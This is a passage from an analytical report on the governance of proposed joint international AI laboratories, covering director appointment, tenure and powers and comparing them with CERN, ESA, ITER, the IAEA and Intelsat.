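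The IMF's written rules let its board choose a managing director by a majority of the votes cast, but in practice the board normally decides by consensus, as Diplomatic Courier noted after Kristalina Georgieva's reappointment in 2024. By long custom, the Europeans choose the IMF's head and the United States chooses the World Bank's. The article welcomed Georgieva's second term but objected to a process that gave powerful countries so much more influence than others.

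Open selection would help an AI lab mainly by giving smaller members a real choice and making an unqualified favourite harder to defend. But a leading researcher at a private company might not apply if a failed application would become public. Candidates must also campaign, and in the UN system some bring promises of extra money from their home governments, known as a "dowry". An AI lab could reduce both problems by keeping the first list of applicants confidential and requiring finalists to disclose any promise made on their behalf. The selection process would not affect the director's conduct after the appointment, when the rules on renewal and removal matter more.

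### Limits on nationality

Governments care about the nationality of senior officials. Across 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, a country's professional staff grew about four percentage points a year faster when one of its nationals was head or deputy head. A country with 100 such staff would gain roughly four extra people in a year. This does not prove favouritism, because having a national at the top may also encourage more people from home to apply.

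NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* quotes the UN General Assembly's position that "as a general rule" senior officials should not have successors of the same nationality. The UN has repeatedly ignored this rule since 2007. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes how France has kept the top post in the department for peace operations, the United States in the department for political affairs, and Russia in the counter-terrorism office. The Security Council's five permanent members make up less than 3% of the UN's membership but received over 20% of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022.

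Restricting only the great powers would not distribute senior posts evenly either. From 1947 to 2007, the countries with the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat relative to their population were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Countries that invested more in diplomacy also tended to hold more senior posts, even after allowing for wealth and military power.

An AI lab could make its rule firmer by writing it into the treaty without the words "as a general rule". The treaty might forbid two successive directors from the same state, or bar nationals of the state that hosts the main computers. Every such rule reduces the number of eligible candidates. If the 12-member lab excluded nationals of its three largest funders, it might lose most of the people who had managed the training of a frontier model. Nationality is also an imperfect sign of loyalty, since a director from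 a small state may owe the job to a large one. A narrower rule would let people of any nationality become director but require a second person to approve any compatriots the director appoints to senior posts.

### Limits on later national employment

Even a director with a single term has to think about the next job. Most international officials have worked elsewhere. The KU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *Career Trajectories of IO Officials* lists 69,473 posts held by 6,870 officials over their careers. Only 31% were at international organisations, and the rest were in governments, universities, charities and companies. The database does not show whether the prospect of such jobs affected anyone's decisions, but Voeten's findings about judges suggest that it can.

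The founders could bar a former director from working for any member government for two or three years. They would have to decide whether to include public universities, where many scientists work. Including them might force a professor on leave to give up a secure post to run the lab, but exempting them would let a government offer the director a well-paid chair at a state institute. The ban would also discourage civil servants, who often have the most experience of dealing with several governments at once.

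The lab would have little power over a director who had already left. It could withhold part of the final salary until the waiting period ended, but a government that wanted to reward a former director could easily replace the money. A rule against member states offering such jobs would be easier to enforce, because other members would notice if a former director became a minister or an ambassador.

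Prospective private employers may influence the director of an AI lab more than governments do. A company could pay a former director several times the lab's salary, partly for knowledge of the lab's models and methods. A two-year waiting period before joining an AI developer or chip supplier would reduce the value of that knowledge, since much of it would be out of date by then. The lab would probably have to pay the director during that time, and some of the best candidates would still turn down the job rather than stay out of the field for so long.

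## What proposals for joint AI institutions give their director

Published designs for joint AI institutions cover research and safety in more detail than the terms, renewals and dismissals that affect a director's loyalty. The fullest plan for a laboratory gives its head wide control over staff and research but does not set a term. The most carefully drafted treaty text does set one, but it would create a body that restricts AI development rather than carrying it out.

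### CFG's laboratory

*Building CERN for AI* (CFG, 2025) proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. An Executive Director would run it, and a Member Representative Board would serve as its council. Each state would nominate one political representative, subject to the board's approval by supermajority. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority.

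The board would appoint the Executive Director and could replace them if necessary. CFG does not set a term, mention renewal or list grounds for dismissal. Major decisions would need a supermajority, but CFG leaves its size to the founders and does not specify which decisions count as major. If dismissal is one of them, a few large investors could probably protect a director whom most members wanted to remove.

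The Executive Director would have more control over senior posts than the heads of CERN, ESA or ITER. Four other directors would run research, infrastructure, security and operations. The Executive Director could appoint, overrule and dismiss all of them without a board vote, because CFG thinks an efficient laboratory needs a head who can choose their own team.

| Decision | Who prepares it or advises | Who decides |
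|---|---|---|
| Appointing or replacing the Executive Director | Not specified | Member Representative Board |
| Appointing or dismissing the other four directors | Not specified | Executive Director |
| Starting a research programme | A panel of independent experts | The five directors |
| Placing a programme in the higher or lower security tier | Not specified | The five directors |
| Major decisions to scale up programmes or release models | Scaling and Deployment Board | Member Representative Board |
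| The laboratory's safety and security rules | The five directors and the Scaling and Deployment Board | Member Representative Board |
| Adding a layer of management | The five directors | Member Representative Board |

The choice of security tier would affect relations between the member states. CFG wants some countries to join as partial members, with access only to the lower tier. If the directors moved a cybersecurity programme to the higher tier, those countries would lose access to it without any vote of the board.

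#### Research on the ARPA model

CFG takes much of its research structure from ARPA, the American military research agency now called DARPA. ARPA gives programme managers a budget and a goal. They choose which projects to fund and stop the ones that are not working, without asking a committee to approve each decision. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended this model for Europe in his 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness.

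CFG calls these managers Programme Directors. A programme would go through these steps:

1. A candidate answers an open call or proposes work in a field the laboratory has chosen.
2. The candidate spends three months improving the plan with a panel of independent experts, who then recommend whether to approve it.
3. The laboratory's directors decide whether to approve the programme and choose its security tier.
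4. The Programme Director awards grants, finds partners and runs the research, with outside reviews at agreed milestones.
5. The programme ends after five to seven years, and the laboratory usually publishes the results or licenses them to companies.

The three-month trial comes from ARIA, a British agency founded in 2023 on the ARPA model. Programme Directors would report directly to the leadership, which would need the board's permission to add a layer of managers above them. The Executive Director would therefore choose few experiments personally, and would influence the research by selecting the people who do and dividing money and processors among them.

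CFG limits that second power by reserving at least 25% of computing and staff spending for basic research, such as work on how neural networks reach their answers. The reserve is meant to keep quick commercial successes from absorbing the budget. The directors could divide the rest as they saw fit.

The ARPA model makes it hard for a council to judge the director by results. CFG wants programmes with potential benefits so large that the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only about one in ten met its goal. If the director starts 20 programmes, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 12% (0.9^20). Luck could therefore leave a good director with no successes after seven years, or give a bad one a success. The member states would have to judge how the director chose and supervised programmes, which is a more technical question than whether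 a collider is on schedule.

ARPA's method is also less suitable for training a very large model, because the work needs one long-serving team and a large share of the computers. CFG therefore adds a second track, in which the laboratory's own staff would do such work, often in secure buildings. Sensitive research with military uses would almost always be done on this track. The Executive Director would be much more like the head of an ordinary laboratory on this track.

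#### The safeguards and their weak points

CFG proposes that the leadership report to the board every quarter. Two independent expert bodies would also report directly to the board. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the most important strategic matters and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releasing models and check whether the laboratory follows its own safety rules. The Executive Director would have no authority over this board's members.

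Other parts of the plan depend more on the leadership's goodwill. The Director of Security would share responsibility for enforcing the safety rules, but the Executive Director could dismiss them at will, so a security director who held up an important release would risk losing the job. The Director of Research would help select the leaders of new programmes and then appoint the expert panels that assess those programmes. Panel members might hesitate to reject a candidate whom the Director of Research clearly preferred.

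CFG also proposes a plan to tighten oversight as models become more dangerous, with the triggering events defined in advance. In one passage, the board and the Executive Director must both approve this plan, but in another the board makes the final decision. Under the first version, a director could veto stronger checks on their own office.

CFG praises ESA for separating the council's strategic oversight from the director-general's control of operations. It also warns that countries with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries. ESA's members have that influence because they can choose which optional programmes to fund. CFG would copy ESA's strong executive without this choice, which helps make the executive acceptable to governments. The director would be more powerful, but finance ministries might be harder to persuade.

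### How CFG's plan differs from CERN

CERN's council votes on new programmes and senior appointments, but the board CFG proposes would not. The board's members would all be political representatives, whereas CERN's council also includes scientific delegates. CFG argues that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would encourage governments to use their influence in private. The two expert bodies would supply the scientific advice that CERN's council gets partly from its own delegates.

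Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, set a stricter test for using CERN's name. They are the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and they want Europe to build a real CERN for AI. They attribute CERN's success to features such as its treaty, its purely public funding, its two delegates per member state and its single main site. By this test, CFG's plan only loosely resembles CERN, because it would accept money from companies, put only politicians on the board and spread much of the research across partner institutions.

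It would also have no treaty of its own. CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships with industry, because negotiating a new international organisation could take years. CFG notes that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed.

EuroHPC is a less encouraging example for hiring. The European Court of Auditors found that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. CFG blames unclear governance, whereas EuroHPC blamed its small administrative team and the shortage of specialists. Both explanations could be true, and CFG sensibly asks the founders to write down which hiring decisions belong to the board and which to the Executive Director.

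Neither route is clearly better for a director's independence. A treaty is harder to change, so it would protect the director from sudden rule changes in Brussels. But it might take so long to negotiate that the laboratory's plans would be outdated when it opened. Hoos and Irgens do not discuss a director's powers, so they support CERN's model mainly for its stable funding and its independence from companies and the Commission.

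### RAISE

The European Commission's nearest equivalent is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which goes back to a 2024 promise by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes her plan for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. The Commission announced RAISE in its 2025 action plan for AI and started a pilot that November. CFG had told the Commission that RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if it was well designed.

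RAISE does not appear to have become a joint AI lab by early December 2026. Hoos and Irgens describe the Commission's AI-for-science effort as largely a set of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Such an effort can pay universities to work together, but it has no council of member states to appoint or dismiss a director-general. Its coordinator can encourage a laboratory in Munich to share its computers with one in Milan, but cannot order it to. RAISE therefore offers little evidence about how to divide power between a director and governments.

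### Whether a CERN for AI is the right aim

One objection to all these plans is that AI differs too much from particle physics. No company was trying to build a better collider than CERN's, but a public AI laboratory would compete with some of the richest companies in the world. CFG itself notes that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice what the proposed laboratory would receive in three years. A public laboratory might spend heavily and still produce models that few people wanted to use.

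CFG answers that money is no longer decisive. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built very good models with relatively few resources, and argues that newer training methods give latecomers a chance. It also expects the laboratory to do research that companies neglect, particularly on making AI reliable. This second argument is more convincing than the DeepSeek example. DeepSeek is a private company that can change direction without consulting several governments, so its success is better evidence for a strong director than for a public laboratory.

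How much authority the director should have also depends on the laboratory's purpose. If it mainly studies reliability, it can succeed without having the best model in the world. CFG wants its design to allow the laboratory to one day extend the capabilities of the most advanced systems as well.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to this ambition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that nobody should build AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe. A joint laboratory might stop countries from racing each other, but its scientists would face the same unsolved safety problem as everyone else. CFG concludes instead that Europe needs a large laboratory to solve that problem. They disagree about whether a laboratory can study the most powerful models without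 first creating a danger it cannot control.

### A director-general for a treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a full treaty. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than it took to train the best openly available models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

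The treaty's director-general would head the Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips, check how their owners use them and supervise permitted training. The body would supervise and restrict AI development in the way the IAEA supervises nuclear material. Its only research would be on better ways of monitoring, and it would not train frontier models itself. Its rules are therefore a poor guide to how freely a laboratory's head should choose experiments. They are more useful for deciding how to handle emergencies and how rival powers can share control of one official.

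#### Appointment and powers

Under Article III, an Executive Council would appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, which could admit others. Countries outside the council would have no vote on the director-general.

| Matter | What the director-general or the technical body can do | What the United States and China can do |
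|---|---|---|
| Training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research | Change them immediately if waiting would create a security risk | End the change after 30 days, unless both approve it |
| Other technical definitions and safeguards | Propose changes | Either can veto them |
| Exceptions to the training limits, such as medical AI | Decide which activities are safe | Either can veto them |
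| A monitored training run | Pause it if the model shows worrying abilities | Either can veto the pause, and inspectors from both must approve the run at the start |
| Information from tests of AI models | Share it with governments or the public to reduce the risk of extinction | Either can veto this, but only before publication |
| A surprise inspection of a suspected site | Analyse the evidence and help keep lists of approved inspectors | Both must approve it |

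The emergency power is the most interesting for other AI institutions because it lets the director-general act quickly while the governments keep control of permanent changes. Suppose researchers find a method that makes small training runs ten times as effective. The director-general could lower the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 operations that afternoon. After 30 days the old threshold would return unless both council members had approved the new one.

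The draft is less clear about whether anyone can cancel an emergency change before its 30 days are up. Such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that nobody can. But another paragraph lets each council member veto any decision of the technical body, and the commentary on the article suggests that this includes rapid decisions. The draft also does not say whether the director-general could keep a change in force indefinitely by issuing it again each time it expires.

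A government could not take back information that the director-general had published. An American veto, for example, would come too late if the director-general had already told the public that an American company had trained a model with dangerous abilities. The draft lets the director-general publish only when they judge it necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, but it does not require anyone else to confirm that judgement.

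The director-general would be weak in other respects. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, so the director would lack the information advantage that most heads of organisations have. The council members would also pay the whole regular budget. The founding texts of CERN, ITER and the IAEA forbid the director-general to take instructions from governments, but Article III does not. It also does not specify who appoints the staff.

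#### Whether one state could block a recall

Either government could almost certainly block the director's recall. The draft requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions" and provides that a proposed change fails without it. It does not define "proactive", but the ordinary meaning of these words would cover a recall, which would be the council's own decision and would change who holds the office.

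Article III probably does not let one government dismiss the director-general on its own. The draft gives the power of recall to the council as a whole, but where it lets a single state act, as in the rule on vetoes, it refers to "each member" of the council. A government that wanted to act alone could still argue that a recall is not proactive, because it is a reaction to the director's conduct.

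A single member could still block a decision if the council grew to ten. As at ITER, one government could therefore keep a director-general in office until the end of the term, but could also refuse a second term.

A government that failed to obtain a recall could still veto the director-general's decisions one after another. The director-general would stay in office but could do little except make emergency changes and publish information. A hostile member of ITER's council has no comparable veto over the daily decisions of ITER's director.

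The draft also has no provision for an acting head. If the two governments could not agree on a successor, it would be unclear whether anyone could use the emergency powers, which belong to the director-general personally. A state that wanted looser limits on AI might welcome such a vacancy. The founders could prevent this by letting a deputy take over automatically until the council chose a new director.

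### Laboratories with a monopoly

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a joint laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, because its members would prohibit such work everywhere else. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote, includes a similar research body called GUARD, along with an international safety commission and a tribunal.

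Both plans are mostly about why the world needs such a laboratory and how to keep it safe, with much less detail on how governments would appoint or dismiss its head. A monopoly would still greatly affect the director's position, because MAGIC's researchers, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, could not threaten to continue the same work elsewhere. A popular director would therefore have less protection against the council.

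The council would also lose the ability governments now have to compare a laboratory's progress and safety record with those of its competitors. If MAGIC's director told the council that a training run was as safe as anyone could make it, the council would have no second laboratory to ask. GUARD's director would at least work within a system that had a separate commission, which could employ its own experts.

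### Intelsat

In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, suggested Intelsat as another model for an international AGI project. Several governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that AGI would mostly have commercial uses, so a shared business is a closer comparison than a physics laboratory. They offer a precedent more than a set of draft rules, so Intelsat's history is the best guide to the authority a director might receive.

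At first Intelsat had no director-general. The American company Comsat managed the satellites and also represented the United States, which began with about 61% of the investment and the votes. Comsat had the engineers, so it could start at once. But other members came to resent that one member's company ran the project and handled its contracts, many of which went to American manufacturers.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, replaced Comsat in stages. A secretary-general took over administration while Comsat continued the technical work under contract. A director-general replaced the secretary-general at the end of 1976, and Comsat's management contract ended in 1979. The first director-general was Santiago Astrain of Chile. The agreements also capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40%.

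Intelsat's board appointed the director-general, subject to confirmation by an assembly of all the governments, but could dismiss the director for cause on its own. It dismissed Richard Colino, an American who had worked for Comsat, in December 1986 after auditors found irregular payments related to the organisation's headquarters. He later pleaded guilty to fraud. The board represented the telecommunications bodies that had invested in Intelsat, many of them state-owned, so this was not quite a dismissal by governments. The case still shows that a rule allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct can work when auditors produce clear evidence.

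A joint AI lab might start as Intelsat did, with an experienced company running the computers while the members built up their own staff. The company could become very hard to replace as it learned how everything worked. Intelsat's members agreed in advance when Comsat's role would end. An AI lab would need a much shorter transition than Intelsat's six years, because a company that managed its training for that long could shape several generations of models.

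### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only institution in this group that governments have agreed to create. China proposed it in July 2025. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July.

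It is unclear whether the WAICO agreement provides for a head. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Such bodies normally have a secretary-general or director-general, so the agreement may well provide for one. But Xinhua's report on the founding, which covers only the headquarters, aims and signatories, does not name a head or explain how the members would choose one.

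WAICO's rules were still undecided shortly before the signing. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI agreements and institutions, giving each one point for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026, when its aims were much clearer than its organisation, WAICO scored one out of five, level with two political declarations and below everything else in the comparison. The July agreement has since given it a founding text and a list of signatories.

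WAICO is also not a joint AI lab. Guey and colleagues say it is meant to widen access to AI and help countries that have fallen behind, and that any sovereign state can join. Its director would probably spend more time on training courses and cooperation agreements than on developing models. The main question about the director's independence concerns China, which proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters. If China also paid most of the budget, the director would find it hard to criticise Chinese policy, even if every member had an equal vote.

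## Which decisions a joint AI lab's director could take alone

No published plan for a joint AI lab divides all of the lab's decisions between the director and the member states. CFG's plan comes closest, but it leaves the founders to choose which decisions are important enough for the states to vote on. CERN, ESA, ITER and the IAEA have each had to settle who makes comparable decisions, such as which experiments to run and who may use their equipment.

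### The decisions and who takes them elsewhere

The last column of the table shows one possible way to divide decisions between an AI lab's director and its council. The director would make most decisions that the lab could correct later, and the council would make most of the irreversible ones.

| Decision at the AI lab | Closest decision elsewhere, and who takes it | Who could take it at the lab |
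|---|---|---|
| Hiring researchers | ESA and IAEA: the director-general appoints ordinary staff | Director |
| Appointing the head of safety | CERN, ESA and ITER: the council appoints senior staff whom the director-general proposes | Council |
| Dividing computing power among teams | CERN: the Finance Committee authorises transfers between budget headings | Director, within shares that the council sets |
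| Choosing or ending a research line | CERN: the director-general's Research Board approves experiments | Director |
| Starting the largest training run | CERN: the Council approves new programmes | Council |
| Pausing a training run | ESA: the participating states can end a programme early | Director, council or head of safety |
| Setting safety requirements | ITER: the Council, with Euratom's agreement and within French law | Council, though the director may tighten them |
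| Publishing research | CERN, ESA and ITER: the founding treaty requires it | Director, except on listed subjects |
| Giving members access to models | ESA: the Council sets the terms on which members receive products | Council |
| Releasing a model | ESA: the Council makes the rules for transferring technology outside the member states | Council for the most capable models, director for the rest |
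| Acting in an emergency | IAEA: the director-general directs the emergency response | Director, for a limited time |

#### Staff, computing power and research lines

The director needs the power to hire, because an AI researcher with several job offers will not wait for the next council meeting. The council can still limit the number of posts, as the councils of CERN and ESA do, but further conditions can do damage. According to CFG, EuroHPC voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring terms and nationality requirements. The director should not appoint the head of safety alone, because that person has to judge the director's own plans.

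How the lab divides its computing power can change what the lab is for. CERN's Financial Protocol sorts the budget under general headings, and the director-general needs the Finance Committee's permission to move money between them. An AI lab's director could get round such a rule without moving any money, because the same processors can train a chatbot one week and a model that designs viruses the next. The council could instead set shares of processor time, for example at least 20% for safety research and at most 10% for work with military uses. The director would then divide the time day to day within those shares.

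CFG would also let the lab's leadership rent spare processors to companies. A director short of money might declare too many processors spare, so the council would need to cap the number.

CERN is the best model for how a joint lab should choose research. Its Council approves objectives and targets for each scientific programme and project, while its Research Board approves experiments (CERN, 2024). A CERN calendar lists the board under the director-general, with the chairs of several experiment committees attending (CERN, 2026). A physicist can therefore get an experiment approved without a vote by governments.

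The IAEA's Board, by contrast, considers every project for which a member requests the agency's help. Under the Statute, it must weigh the project's feasibility, funding and safety standards, and the fair distribution of resources. Such a review is reasonable when a project needs uranium, but an AI lab may start dozens of experiments in a week. Its director should also be able to end a research line, even if the team objects, because a failing project uses processors that another team could use.

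#### Training runs and safety requirements

The lab's council should vote on the largest training run, because that run can use a large part of the budget and produce a model with abilities that no earlier model had. It is most like a new programme at CERN, which CERN's Council has to define as well as approve. The lab's council could define the run by setting the maximum amount of computation, the kinds of data and the tests the model must pass during training.

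Figures from Scher and colleagues show that smaller runs finish too quickly for this. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that training uses half of a chip's capacity. A lab with 11,400 such chips, enough to match the computing time promised to EFAI, would therefore perform about 5.6 × 10^18 operations a second. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the lab could repeat that training in eight days. A run of 10^26 operations would take almost seven months. The council could easily vote on the longer run in advance, but the shorter one might end before the delegates had time to read the papers.

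The director, the council and the head of safety should each be able to pause any training run immediately. A pause wastes little work if the lab can resume training from a recently saved copy of the model.

The director should not set the safety requirements, because that would mean choosing the pass mark for the lab's own model. At ITER, the director-general is responsible for complying with rules that come from French law and the Council. An AI lab's council could adopt the requirements and let the director make them stricter, but not looser without its consent. If a model narrowly failed a test of whether it could help someone grow a dangerous virus, the director could delay its release for more tests but could not lower the standard alone.

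#### Publication, access and release

CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available. ESA's convention lets the scientists responsible for an experiment use the results first, and ITER can delay publication for a reasonable time to protect its inventions. These rules leave a director-general little choice, which suits physics and space science. An AI lab would sometimes have good reason to keep results secret, since a paper on a cheaper training method also helps people who want to build a dangerous model. The director could publish most work freely but send papers on listed subjects, such as cyberattacks, to a security review.

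The council should decide how much access each member gets, because any choice by the director would favour some of the governments that vote on renewal. ESA supplies a programme's products to any member that helped pay for it, on terms that two-thirds of all members must approve. The ITER Agreement, as published by the European Commission, applies its rules on information and inventions equally to every member. Neither organisation promises better access to a state that pays more, though a government contributing 28% of an AI lab's budget might well demand it. The director would apply the council's terms and could suspend a member's access for a few days if that member misused a model.

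CFG suggests three ways to release models outside the membership, depending on how dangerous they are. The lab would at first publish its models openly. It would license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones on its own computers so that customers never received a copy. Because the lab cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, the council should vote before the lab publishes any model above an agreed level of ability. The director could open or close a service that the lab runs itself without a vote, as long as the model met the safety requirements, because the lab can switch such a service off.

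#### Emergencies

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists directing the emergency response among the tasks of the IAEA's director-general. The head of an AI lab would need a similar power if someone stole a model or used one to attack hospitals. The director could disconnect computers, suspend access and pause training without asking the council, then inform it within a day. The power should cover only steps that contain the danger and can later be reversed by the council. It should not cover sending the model to several governments so that they could prepare their defences, since nobody could take the copies back.

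A government may also cause an emergency. If the country hosting a joint lab's computers told the lab to cut off foreign users, as the United States told Anthropic to do in June 2026, the director would have to choose between that country and the rest of the council. ESA's premises and archives are inviolable, which gives its director-general some protection against a host government, but ITER must obey French law on safety and on protection from malicious acts. An AI lab's founding treaty would need to specify which of the host's orders the director must obey.

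### Tripling a training budget in July

Suppose the lab has budgeted €100 million for its largest training run this year. With half of the money left, the model is still improving quickly, and the director-general wants to raise the total to €300 million. The member states would have to provide the extra €200 million. In all four organisations, the director-general could propose the increase, but nobody could approve it without the states.

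| Rules | Who approves the new money | Majority | Likely wait from 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Council, after the Finance Committee has examined the request | Two-thirds of members voting | Two to three months |
| ESA | The states taking part in the programme, voting in the Council | Two-thirds of participants | Two weeks to six months |
| ITER | Council | All members if the total budget rises, otherwise consensus or a weighted vote | Up to six months |
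| IAEA | Board, then the General Conference | Two-thirds of the votes in each | Two to three months |

CERN says its Finance Committee meets four times a year. Its Council meets slightly more often, with sessions about eleven weeks apart on average between the 185th, in June 2017 (CERN, 2017), and the 228th, on 25 and 26 June 2026 (CERN, *Restricted and Open Council*, 2026). A request on 1 July would have just missed the June session. If the Council had written a spending limit into the programme's definition, the €200 million increase would also need the votes of 17 of the 25 members. The director could instead take the money from other work, but would then need the Finance Committee's permission to move it between headings.

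ESA's rules are the quickest if the chair of the Council cooperates. Under its rules of procedure, the ESA Council meets at least twice a year, but the chair can call an extraordinary meeting alone or at the request of three members. Members must receive the papers at least ten days before the meeting. A refusal would be hard to overturn, because reopening a decision within 12 months requires the same majority as the original decision did.

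The size of the programme would also matter at ESA, because any participant may withdraw once the cumulative overrun exceeds 20%. If the training run were a separate programme, a cost increase from €100 million to €300 million would let every participant leave. In a €1.2 billion programme, the same €200 million increase would be an overrun of only 17%, and they would all have to stay. A director under these rules would have good reason to combine several runs in one large programme.

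ITER's Council agrees on a total budget for each phase and on how far the annual figures may depart from it. An increase inside that range could pass by a weighted vote, but one member could block anything larger. The director-general can request an extraordinary session, but the Council decides whether to hold it. Even if the vote were unanimous, the money might not arrive, since several members expected to pay less cash than planned in 2026.

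At the IAEA, the director-general would prepare the budget estimate and the Board would send it to the General Conference, which meets every September. If every member voted, the director would need 24 of the 35 votes on the Board and then 119 of the 178 at the conference, using Wasil and colleagues' 2024 membership figure. If the conference refused, it would return the estimate to the Board. A director who asked in October might have to wait almost a year, unless the Board or a majority of the members requested a special session.

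A gift could be quicker, because ESA's director-general may accept one, subject to the Council's directions, as long as its conditions fit the agency's purpose. ESA's financial rules still require a budget for externally funded work, and the Council must see it. An AI lab would need at least as strict a rule, because a chipmaker could otherwise donate processor time and help decide which model the lab trained.

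The training run could continue during these waits. At the existing rate of spending, the remaining €50 million would last until December, so waiting until September for a decision would only prevent the lab from using more processors over the summer. The director could have avoided that delay by asking in the spring for permission to expand the run if the model reached a certain score by July.

### The case for a strong director

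Speed is the most obvious reason to let the director decide. At ITER, disputes over design changes lasted for months before Bigot obtained the authority to settle them. CERN's management closed LEP five days after the committee supervising its experiments met, and the full Council did not meet until December. But management could act that quickly because the Council had already approved the closure date. The LEP example therefore supports giving a director freedom within an approved plan more than letting a director change the plan.

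A single technical authority also makes the parts of a project more likely to fit together. ELDO's rockets failed while nobody was in charge of the whole vehicle, and ITER had to join sectors of its vacuum vessel that two groups of manufacturers had built to different margins of error. An AI lab could have similar trouble if its training-data team and its safety-testing team defined harmful text differently. But central authority does not prevent every fault. ELDO's inquiry found some of the worst wiring inside a single German stage, and CERN's managers missed a large rise in the LHC's costs even though they controlled the project.

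A strong director could also keep governments from turning research decisions into bargains over national shares. Six members make ITER's superconducting cable because of such a bargain. CFG says political interference has held back the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council. An AI lab that had to buy processors in proportion to members' contributions might end up with several kinds that worked badly together.

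But such bargains also help to raise money, as does ESA's rule on returning contracts to the states that fund it. A director who ignored national interests might make better purchases but have a much smaller budget.

Giving the director more power does not end the bargaining. The IAEA's director-general can fill senior posts without a vote, yet some of those posts still go to nationals of large members such as Russia and the United States. Governments that cannot bargain in the council can try to bargain with the director instead, where the other members cannot see what they ask for.

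Close supervision can also distract a council from larger questions. CFG argues that many public institutions scrutinise small items of spending but neglect strategic decisions, and it blames added bureaucracy for a decline in DARPA's later work. A draft agenda from CERN (2025) contains a mild example. The Council was due to vote on hosting Open Research Europe, a publishing initiative, for a five-year trial, but it was to receive the report on whether CERN had achieved its main objectives for 2021 to 2025 only for information. The Council can still ask hard questions about a report it does not vote on.

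### The case for a strong council

A joint AI lab's models could have great military and economic value, and few governments would let a jointly appointed official decide how they are used. The American order of June 2026 shows how quickly a government may intervene once it considers access to a model strategic. CERN's director-general has more freedom partly because CERN does no military work and publishes its findings.

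A strong council would protect some members more than others. At the OPCW, the United States used its contribution to press for the dismissal of the director-general, José Bustani, and many states that had doubts abstained. A country that paid for a quarter of an AI lab could apply similar pressure before each council vote, so holding more votes would give it more opportunities. This is a reason to require a large majority for military projects and releases, and to let the director decide on ordinary experiments without a vote.

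The director knows more than the council, which is another argument for council control, but voting does little to inform the council. In 2001 CERN's Finance Committee learned of the LHC's cost overrun from the director-general, and it took outside reviewers to expose the weaknesses in management. CERN's timetable for June 2026 set aside 68 minutes for the five-year plan and the next year's draft budget. Two committees had already examined them, but a delegate who relied on that discussion alone would have learned little. To judge whether a model is safe, a council needs its own experts with access to the test results more than it needs another item to vote on.

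The most serious argument against giving the director wide authority is that they might gain personal control of a very powerful model. A director with access to the only copy could use it to make money, help one government or resist dismissal. None of the four organisations is closely comparable, because a model can be copied onto hard drives, unlike CERN's collider. OpenAI is a closer comparison. Its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned within five days because the staff and Microsoft supported him.

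Formal votes may therefore be weak protection against a director who controls the staff and the machines. The lab could require approval from two people from different member states before anyone copies an advanced model, so that the director could not take a copy alone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve a monitored training run in writing.

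The same danger can come from the council. If eight of a lab's 12 members wanted to use a model to identify anonymous critics of their governments, a director who had to carry out the council's decisions would be expected to help. The founders could ban some uses in the lab's convention, so that neither the director nor the council could permit them. CERN's convention bans military work in this way, and changing it requires written acceptance by every member state.

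### Arrangements that share the decision

Member states can supervise the director without having the council vote on everything. They can approve a general plan and control exceptions to it, or give part of the supervision to people who are available between council meetings.

#### A research plan with spending limits

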